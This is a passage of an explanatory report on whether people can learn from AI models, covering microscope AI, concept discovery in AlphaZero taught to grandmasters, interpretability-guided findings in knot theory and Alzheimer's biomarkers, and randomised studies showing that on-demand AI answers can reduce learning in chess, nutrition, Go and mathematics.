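These gains are much larger than a player could expect in practice. The team picked 100 positions in which the model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over Stockfish's move, because detecting differences of the usual size would have taken tens of thousands of games. The experiment shows that the predicted effect is real for weaker and middling players, but it doesn't measure how often the effect matters. In the top group, the predicted advantage didn't appear. Narayanan and colleagues note that strong players are harder to model, so the predictions for them may have been wrong.

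It also tested results rather than learning. Nobody told the players why the first move was chosen, or checked whether they found better moves on their own afterwards. The model behind the recommendations is a large neural network, no easier to interpret than Stockfish's. Narayanan and colleagues warn that this kind of help could even slow a player's progress by steering him away from the positions he most needs to practise. A 1000-rated student who always heads for endings that suit his current level may not improve. A later section describes a chess club experiment that did measure what players retained.

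A student might learn more from the two evaluations together than from either alone. When Stockfish's score for a position is high but players at his level do badly from it, they are missing something he could study. Narayanan and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing their recommendations with ten of the readable terms from Stockfish's old evaluation. For weaker players, help tended to be worth most when the opponent's king was weak. There was no such link for strong players. They suggest that weaker players may be able to build up an attack but not know how to finish it. The finding is preliminary, but a coach could act on it by setting more checkmate exercises.

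## Extracting knowledge that people do not yet have

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero only for ideas that people already have, such as mobility or king safety. AlphaZero plays far better than the people who wrote the chess books, so it may well have learned ideas that no book contains.

### Using a predictor as a microscope

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a proposal called microscope AI, in which people build a predictor to study it rather than to use its answers. Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with him but warns that it gives Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's views.

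Under this proposal, developers train a predictive model on a lot of data. Researchers then inspect the model to find out what it has learned, and people use those findings to decide what to do. The model never acts. Olah compares this with Google Translate, which gives users translations. A microscope version would instead let a linguist look up what the network had learned about the two languages.

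The pneumonia project described earlier shows how this could work. The pattern that asthmatics died less often was dangerous to use for forecasting. But a doctor who read it as a finding about past care could have concluded that fast, aggressive treatment works very well, and asked which other patients should get it.

The claimed benefit is safety. An agent, a system that acts on its own, can do harm before anyone notices a fault in it. A model that people only study can affect the world only through what they learn from it, and they can test a finding before acting on it. Olah complained that people who worry about AI safety had accepted that somebody must build agents.

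However, this benefit depends on people choosing not to deploy the model. Training a model for study doesn't limit how its weights can be used, so anyone with a copy can connect it to other systems. The proposal also doesn't suit every decision. A doctor responding to a sepsis alert needs an answer about one patient within minutes, and studying a model could only improve what she knew before her shift.

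### Doubts about the proposal

Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and put more hope in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing models before release. People need time to read a model, understand what they find and act on it, so a company that lets its system act directly will usually be faster. Hubinger suggests that microscopes might still catch on if researchers come to value understanding a model above its benchmark scores, or if the leading group of developers is far enough ahead to go slowly.

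The other doubt is whether anyone can read a large network well enough. Olah, who was more optimistic than most, thought that with enough work people could translate a network into code they could follow, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. He also expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improved to roughly human ability, and then to stay sharply defined but become increasingly alien. If he was right, the knowledge people most want from a microscope would also be the hardest for them to understand.

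Seven years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on networks' internal mechanisms in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They find that methods for understanding models still lag behind what models can do, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

Automation might help. *Mechanist* (2026) presents a system with a library of 32 methods for analysing networks. A user states a scientific question and what would count as success, and the system finds relevant features, runs the experiments and evaluates the results. This could save a lot of work, but the user must still decide whether to believe the system's account of the network. It also means relying again on a system that acts on its own, though only inside a laboratory.

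### Looking for concepts in AlphaZero's choices

Chess is a good place to test whether people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a network, because engines have been stronger than people for decades and researchers can easily count how often a player finds a particular move. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find new concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports the results in more detail.

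AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the result, with a search that tries out lines of play. At the end of the search it has one preferred line and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if a plan works by increasing something, such as the activity of White's pieces, some direction in the activations should give a higher reading along the preferred line than along a rejected one. They looked for the simplest such direction:

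minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same depth in the rejected line. The concept vector v is a list of weights, and v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, as a probe does. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

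A small invented example has three activations and two steps. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in this example the reading must be at least 1 higher in the preferred line.

| Preferred line minus rejected line | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Step 2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

A weight of 1 on the first activation gives differences of 2 and 1, which are large enough. A weight of 2 on the second gives differences of 1.0 and 1.2, which are also large enough, but the total weight is 2 instead of 1. The method therefore chooses the first vector and ignores the other two activations.

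One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. A pair of lines ten moves long sets only ten conditions on a vector with that many weights, so a huge number of vectors would meet them, and most would be meaningless. To narrow the choice, the researchers added more rejected lines, including some that branch off from the preferred line only after a move or two. They also skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because it might have chosen between those almost at random.

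This method needs chess positions but no list of human concepts. Schut and colleagues took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. Any difference between them is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is less likely to be a beginner's principle.

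The researchers also looked for evidence of chess knowledge that people lack. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In the layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games covered 7,857. In the raw description of the board, the counts were almost equal, at 728 and 730, so the difference doesn't seem to come from greater variety in the positions. This is weak evidence of unknown chess ideas, because some of the extra directions may represent kinds of position that people avoid for good reasons.

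### Testing the concepts on a weaker network

Many of the vectors were not useful for teaching because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to another network.

For each vector, the researchers searched for other positions in which it separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and used these as examples of the concept. The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. They chose the latest version that picked the finished program's best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, so that the student could play chess but had apparently not learned the concept.

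The student learned to imitate the finished program on some of the examples, and was then scored on how often it agreed with the program on examples it hadn't seen. For comparison, another student with the same teacher trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

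Students that studied a concept also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. So part of the benefit of studying a concept may come from its examples being better chess training in general, perhaps because the right move matters more in them.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in human games, and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games:

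novelty = error when rebuilding from human games − error when rebuilding from AlphaZero's games

They kept a vector only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty filter is fairly lenient, since a concept passes if AlphaZero's games describe it even slightly better than human games do. The filter can't show that no grandmaster has had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that the new concepts may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage. They think the novelty may lie in the kinds of position where AlphaZero applies them.

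### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. First they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated. Finally, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers had randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last rounds.

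| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total (derived by adding the rows) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal prints the fourth player's last result as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the study's design and the player's reported gain of 6 percentage points.

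One puzzle shows what the players had to find. A grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural move that develops the piece towards the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 first. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop then goes to e3. The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn stands on h6.

A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, by the usual values nine points of material for six. It gets no immediate attack in return and goes on developing its pieces. White is still better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable. Without that pawn, White would be losing.

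In another puzzle for the same concept, White sacrifices a pawn right in front of their own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept called part of the plan "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Nobody has a good name for this concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that it involves using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the placement of pieces, but they warn that their description may miss part of it. They also compared the concept's vector with those for known concepts and found links to space (the area of the board a player controls) and to recapturing pieces. A student could not work out when to sacrifice the queen from either the description or these links.

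If the grandmaster really learned the concept, he learned it without a definition. That would be encouraging for Olah's proposal, because people could use some alien concepts before anyone had put them into words. It would also fit Shannon's observation that a person can grasp a general idea from one or two examples.

### What the improvement shows

The four players together improved from 25% to 46%. If every puzzle counts as a separate test, the 95% confidence interval for this gain is about 3 to 39 percentage points. This is some evidence of an improvement, but its size is highly uncertain. The differences between the players could easily be due to chance, since a single puzzle changes most of their scores by eight percentage points.

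Schut and colleagues report that players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept on average, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. They also report that scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. By the usual formula, any set of whole-number changes that fits these counts and averages 0.85 has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which may still be statistically significant but isn't overwhelming. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

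A larger problem is that the researchers report no comparison group of grandmasters. They had a comparison group for the weaker networks, some of which studied random positions instead of examples of a concept. They could similarly have given some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions, followed by the same final puzzles. Without such a group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

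A player could also have improved just by learning to look for quiet, strange-looking moves, since those were the answers to the twelve earlier puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players routinely search for moves that aren't obvious, so the lesson should have influenced them less than it would weaker players. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the explanation, because even a world champion benefits from a hint about which kind of move to spend time on.

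The scoring also leaves room for doubt, because a puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. Players may have been marked wrong for choosing a different move that was just as good. They could also have raised their scores by learning to imitate AlphaZero's style without choosing better moves. Another strong engine could have helped by measuring how much worse each player's moves were than the best available, before and after the lesson.

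The researchers used the network's internals to choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters never saw a concept vector. They studied positions, moves and lines, as players have always done with engines, and didn't know which puzzles belonged to the same concept.

So the study doesn't directly test this report's opening claim that people who study a model's workings learn more than people who see only its answers. All four players saw answers. A good test would compare these lessons with lessons chosen without looking inside the network, such as positions where AlphaZero's move surprises strong players. If both sets taught equally well, a coach could collect surprising moves and skip the mathematics.

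### A clue about knots

Mathematicians and researchers at DeepMind had already used a predictor in a similar way in 2021, to study knots. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and many different numbers can describe it. Some come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, called the signature, comes from algebra. The mathematicians suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

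In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. The network did much better than chance, which suggested that the connection existed. They then measured how much small changes in each input affected the prediction, and three of the numbers had the largest effects. The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed a formula relating it to the signature.

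The mathematicians' first guess fitted large sets of examples, but they found knots for which it was false. They then proved a corrected version. They had used the network to find which few numbers to think about, but the proof does not depend on whether the network was accurate or whether they had understood it correctly.

### A clue about Alzheimer's disease

A medical case from January 2026 followed the same pattern but had much weaker confirmation. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is the company's own account of its work on Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights built by another company, Prima Mente. The training data covered human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Some of it came from the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

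Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, so Goodfire's researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

They first used linear probes, which showed that the last layer of Pleiades accurately encoded both the methylation of a fragment and its length. But a probe can't show which information the classifier uses, so they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly related to fragment length.

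Goodfire then tested this clue without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 possible inputs. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful and fitted a logistic regression to them, producing a small, readable predictor of the kind described early in this report. They also built similar predictors from the methylation data and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, then tested all the predictors on 25 people from a separate study.

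| Inputs | AUROC for the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The test doesn't depend on whether Goodfire interpreted Pleiades correctly, because the small predictor would have ranked the 25 people just as well even if the nine features meant something else. A wrong interpretation would only have wasted some time on a useless hypothesis, whereas in the safety audits described in the earlier section on large networks, it could leave a dangerous model in use.

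The result is still uncertain. With 25 people, the fragment-length predictor could be anything from slightly better than chance to nearly perfect, and its interval overlaps with the one for methylation. On Parkinson's disease data it scored 0.51, no better than chance. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a predictor that didn't work on other laboratories' data could also have scored 0.51.

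Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected, not the disease. If a clinic stored its patients' blood differently from the healthy volunteers' blood, the fragments could differ in length for that reason alone, and the network would have learned the clinic's practices, as the X-ray networks did. Testing the network on people from a separate study makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Goodfire says larger tests are under way. According to the trade magazine GEN, Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time.

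Goodfire makes the modest and plausible claim that reading the model helped its researchers decide what to test first. Researchers could have found this pattern without looking inside a network. Fragment length is already an active subject in cancer research, and anyone with the blood data could have tested it for Alzheimer's, but they could also have tested thousands of other things.

### Knowledge that comes with its own proof

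People can sometimes get new knowledge from a model without looking inside it, for example when a language model proves a new theorem and writes the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from the axioms or from something already proved. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that passes is valid no matter who or what wrote it, so people can trust a model's proof without knowing how the model found it or reading its activations.

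People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a definition in the Lean version is slightly wrong, the computer may have verified a different and much easier theorem. But checking this requires reading only a page or two of definitions, rather than studying billions of weights. If the model writes its proof only in ordinary mathematical prose, mathematicians have to check the proof themselves, but they don't need access to the network for that either.

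A checked proof warrants more trust than anything described so far in this report. Even the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest, which anyone can read in full, is wrong about a third of the time. But a machine-checked proof can run to thousands of small, correct steps from which a reader learns almost nothing, like the 900,000 lines behind Shannon's rook move. A mathematician who wants to use the idea elsewhere still has to work out what it is, though she can do so from the proof.

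Most knowledge can't be proved from axioms. The only way to find out whether people with Alzheimer's have shorter DNA fragments in their blood, for example, is to test more people. A language model could still suggest the hypothesis in plain words, and a laboratory could test it without knowing how the model came up with it. This is a serious alternative to the microscope, because it needs no interpretability and the suggestion is already in a form that people can use.

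But a model can suggest an idea in words only if it has learned to connect the idea with words. Pleiades produces DNA sequences and AlphaZero produces moves, so researchers cannot ask either one for an explanation. A language model writing about them would, like the researchers, have to work from their outputs or activations. The case for a microscope is therefore strongest for predictors like these, which learn from raw data that nobody has yet managed to describe.

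## When people keep what a model has shown them

Schut and colleagues showed four grandmasters AlphaZero's moves during practice, then gave them a final set of puzzles without the moves. A test of learning has to withhold this help. Someone can play superbly by copying an engine, so their results during practice are weak evidence of what they can do alone.

### Measuring skill that lasts

Suppose two groups of students can each find the best move in 40% of positions. One group practises for a month with an engine and gets 90% of the practice positions right, while the other practises alone and gets 50%. When both are then tested on new positions without the engine, the first group gets 45% and the second 55%. A researcher who looked only at the practice scores would have recommended the engine, even though the students who practised alone improved more.

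To get the second pair of figures, researchers should take the tool away and also assign people to groups at random, because people who ask for help differ from people who don't. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants who asked an AI for help did worse once they no longer had it, but this may only be because weaker solvers ask for help more often.

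The final problems must also be new, or people can pass by remembering the answers. The test should come some time after practice, because a test on the same day could favour the wrong method. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which harder practice lowered performance at first but improved what people later remembered and could apply elsewhere. Researchers also need a group that practises without help, or they can compare two kinds of help but can't tell whether either is better than none.

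Motivation is harder to control. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. People did better with an AI, but when the researchers took it away, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, objects to an experiment of this kind because participants earned the same however long they took. Someone who has let an AI answer a dozen questions may see no reason to work hard on the next one. The drop would then reflect lost motivation rather than lost skill, and it might disappear by the next day.

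### The chess clubs

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran an experiment that avoids most of these problems. It lasted 12 weeks and involved 216 chess club members, about half of them 18 or younger. All had trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150. They continued their usual coaching and also played training games on an app against an engine set to their level.

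*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a page about the project, shows what the students saw. In important positions, the app indicated that there was an optimal move to find but didn't reveal it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. Every student got these tips. The researchers also gave some students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it, along with the idea behind the move and a suggested continuation.

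The students without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. A percentage gain depends on how researchers score the test, so these figures are better for comparing the two groups than for judging how much either improved. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the gap remained in tests several weeks after training ended. The students with the button therefore probably did not just need a few days to get used to playing without it.

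Both groups improved more than club members who didn't use the app, according to Glessmer, so the app may have helped even the students who had the button. But club members weren't randomly assigned to use the app or go without it, and those who went without may have been less keen on chess.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* gives the researchers' explanation of the gap. Students with the button did better in training games at first, but the others gradually caught up. Button use rose from about five presses per game in the first week to about 11 by the twelfth, or once every three to four moves.

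They also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, this would have cut a gain of 64% to about 49%. Lost practice would then explain 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and what happened within the games would have to explain the other 19. Proportionality is only an assumption, but the button may have done harm both by reducing practice and by making each game less instructive.

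Requests in very easy or very difficult positions made little difference to learning. The harm came from requests in hard positions where the student might have found the move with some effort. This finding is less secure than the difference between the groups because students chose when to press the button, but it fits the idea that they lost the benefit of trying.

The students knew the button was limiting their learning. One said that using it wouldn't help in games against people, and many said it made training less rewarding. When asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had the button picked a version with no tips. Skilled players also relied on it too much. The button reduced learning less for students who already spent more hours a week on chess, but they still learned less than similar students without it.

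The button gave students more explanations as well as more answers, yet they learned less, so a lack of explanations can't account for any of the 34-point gap. The other group also saw the best moves and the reasons for them, but only after trying to find the moves themselves.

Most players consult an engine after a game rather than during it. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a large chess website who could request engine analysis of their games. Analysis of failures was associated with better play later, and analysis of successes with worse play, yet players were far more likely to request it after a success. This suggests that reviewing lost games with an engine is the better habit, but the players chose which games to analyse. A retitled version of the paper, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), focuses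 on this self-selection.

### Reasons with and without an answer

The chess app changed several things at once, including how much the students practised. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used a much simpler task to separate the effect of seeing reasons from the effect of seeing answers. They showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat.

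Every fact came up in three questions, mixed in with questions about other facts. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third, without help, measured what they had learned. Gajos and Mamykina calculated the improvement as a share of the improvement still possible:

learning = (share right on third questions − share right on first questions) ÷ (1 − share right on first questions)

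Someone who goes from 60% to 80% scores 0.5, because they closed half the gap to 100%. If someone gets worse, the formula divides by the first share instead. Using the second questions in place of the third measures the immediate benefit of the help.

In two comparison conditions of each experiment, people answered without help. In one, they learned afterwards only whether they were right, and in the other they also saw an explanation. The third condition had a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant.

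| Experiment | What people saw on the second question | Immediate benefit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Afterwards: right or wrong | 0.167 | 0.189 |
| | Afterwards: right or wrong, and explanation | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| | Before answering: AI's answer and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 |
| 2 (268 people) | Afterwards: right or wrong | 0.110 | 0.157 |
| | Afterwards: right or wrong, and explanation | 0.178 | 0.354 |
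| | After a first answer: AI's answer and explanation, with a chance to change | 0.391 | 0.121 |
| 3 (221 people) | Afterwards: right or wrong | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| | Afterwards: right or wrong, and explanation | 0.144 | 0.320 |
| | Before answering: AI's explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 |

All three versions of the AI helped people answer the question in front of them, but only the version that gave an explanation without a recommended answer taught them more than being told "right" or "wrong" did. That version added 0.20 to people's learning, a clearly significant difference that appeared again when Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new people. When the explanation came with an answer, it added only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance.

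A person who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to notice which meal contains avocado. This takes only a moment, but it makes them use the fact. If the screen also shows a recommendation to choose the meal on the left, they can answer correctly without reading the explanation.

In the second experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, as in the third apartment experiment, but they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. Trying first is therefore not always enough. People who got feedback with an explanation also answered first and read the same sentence, yet they learned far more.

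Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay closer attention to a verdict on their own answer than to optional advice. People may also have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about its reasons. The instructions warned that the AI might be wrong, which may have discouraged people from memorising what it told them. But the third experiment used the same methods, and people did learn from the AI, so doubt can't be the whole explanation.

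The second experiment suggests that even after trying a problem on their own, students may learn little from an AI's finished answer if nothing makes them compare it with theirs. This is a problem for a popular piece of advice to teachers, proposed in *The Effortless Trap* (2026), that software should unlock the AI only after students have tried a hard problem on their own. That rule would still have prevented the worst use of the chess button.

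The experiments have limits. Half of the paid participants finished the first experiment within six minutes, and nobody tested what people remembered the next day. The AI was always right, so the experiments don't show the effect of wrong explanations, which might have taught people something false. Arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the third experiment but to the answer in the other two. People who enjoy thinking hard gained more from explanations alone (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

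A sepsis display could work the same way, listing the worrying signs without giving a score. Doctors might learn more from it, but hospitals buy the software to warn them. The chess student loses nothing by waiting for the answer, while a patient could die if the display left out a correct warning.

Some people do learn from answers and explanations together. Gajos and Mamykina cite an earlier study in which chess players learned from recommended moves when the explanations contained carefully chosen chess knowledge. The two researchers suspect that chess players think about a position regardless of what the screen shows. The chess-club results suggest that even keen players don't always.

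### What Go professionals learned after AlphaGo

Professional Go players had far stronger reasons to learn from a machine than someone comparing two meals. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, players could study its games, but they couldn't use the program to evaluate other moves. In October 2017, developers released Leela Zero, a free program of similar design that anyone could run, and analysis tools soon followed.

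Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this delay to ask which kind of information had helped. They analysed 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played against one another between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move they calculated:

gap = chance of winning after Leela Zero's move − chance of winning after the player's move

Leela Zero estimated the player's chance of winning after its own move and after the move he chose. If those chances are 52% and 49%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points. Players had no computer help in these games, apart from any who cheated, so a smaller gap reflects skill they had kept.

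The gap hardly changed between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero. After the release, it fell markedly in the first 50 moves of a game, but not in moves 51 to 140.

Other things in Korean Go could have changed at the same time, so Shin and colleagues looked for players who had missed the new tools. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little access to powerful computers. After the tools came out, the gap fell by 0.28 percentage points more per move among players who could use them than among those in the military, which adds up to about 7 percentage points over 25 opening moves. Military service had made no significant difference to the gap before AlphaGo.

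In the period when players had only AlphaGo's moves, the corresponding figure was 0.08 points and not significant. Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the AI's reasoning process and not from its actions alone. The figures don't fully support such a sharp contrast, because the standard error for the earlier period implies a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.34, which includes the later result of 0.28. AlphaGo's moves may also have helped, but this comparison was too small to detect it.

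The tools showed several promising moves, the chance of winning after each, and the replies the program expected. They didn't show how the network calculated those chances, so it is also a stretch to call what they displayed a reasoning process. A player could try his own idea, see how many points it lost, and follow the sequence of moves that refuted it. He could do this for any position from his own games, whereas DeepMind had released only 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself. The tools therefore gave professionals more examples, more relevant ones, and more information about each.

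The programs also gave players a good way to study. Professionals who review a game have already thought hard about every move, so the program's evaluations give them feedback on their own decisions. Because players had access to the program's reasons and also put in their own effort, the Korean data can't show how much each contributed.

It is also unclear what the players remembered. Openings repeat, so a professional can memorise the program's choices, but later positions are almost always new. Players who had learned general principles should have improved there too, although Shin and colleagues point out that the middle of the game may be too complex. Their measure also favours anyone who copies Leela Zero, because the same program judges the moves. But winners had smaller gaps than losers, so the measure reflects more than imitation.

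Later studies confirm the improvement but not its cause. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found the clearest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which covers 5.8 million decisions from 1950 to 2021, also finds better decisions after AlphaGo. It attributes part of the gain to new moves, so the improvement did not come only from avoiding old mistakes.

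In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the quality of single moves and measured tension, which is how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have kept tension higher than earlier players did, and closer to the level in games between strong programs. The increase extends to the middle of the game, so memorised openings can't explain all of it.

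But tension had been rising since about 2008, when much weaker Go programs were improving, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. High tension isn't in itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce even more of it. Human players make more mistakes as fights accumulate, and Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have learned to enter complex positions but still find them hard to handle.

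### The same pattern in classrooms

School trials can show whether the chess-club result holds in other subjects. In a mathematics trial in Turkey, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), some students practised with plain access to GPT-4 and others with a version that gave hints instead of answers. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the plain version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI access. The hint-giving version removed most of this harm.

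Both versions could explain mathematics, so the harm probably came from the ready answers. Students who got hints did roughly as well as those who had worked without AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that giving students answers can hinder learning, but weaker evidence that an AI's explanations improve it.

The harm may take a long time to appear. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students in which homework scores rose by 18% within six months of students starting to use AI, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 to 24%, but this drop took about two years to show fully. The study was observational and relied on students' own reports of when they had started using AI. Its result depends on the assumption that they would otherwise have developed like students who hadn't yet started.

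By contrast, The Hechinger Report describes an online programming course where students did better on the final exam when an AI tutor chose problems to match their level than when they worked through a fixed series. The tutor's inventor equated the difference to six to nine months of schooling but admitted that the conversion was imprecise, and the paper was still a draft in March 2026. Unlike the chess button, which reduced the amount of useful struggle, this tutor increased it.

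An older case from chess is similar. INSEAD Knowledge reports on research by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka into the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s. Western players could buy them, but Soviet players couldn't because of a microchip shortage. The researchers used this difference to estimate the computers' effect and found that access improved players' performance considerably. The computers served as training partners, and players had to find every move themselves, so people can evidently learn a lot from a black box if it makes them think.

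### Testing interpretability by itself

None of these studies varied only the readability of a model. The Meal Assistant was a simulation whose explanations researchers had prepared, and the chess app and the Go tools presented the output of black-box models. So the trials show when people learn from reasons, but not whether reasons taken from a readable model teach them more than a coach's explanation or a list of good moves.

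*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment on noughts and crosses in which people repeatedly chose between two moves and then learned which was better. One group also saw explanations generated from a program that a computer had learned from data. As the title indicates, such explanations can harm as well as help. Both groups took a 15-question test before and after. The final test used rotated and flipped versions of the original positions, so it tested whether people recognised the same pattern in a new place, but not how well they would play in unfamiliar positions.

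Chess would allow a stricter test, because Stockfish 16 can still run with its old, readable evaluation. Every student would choose a move first, then see the program's scores for that move and for the best one. Half of them would also see how each score divides into terms such as material, mobility and king safety. Both groups would study the same positions for the same time, and a month later they would solve new ones without the program. Two more groups could see the same displays before choosing a move, which would show whether readable terms help students who haven't yet tried the position themselves.
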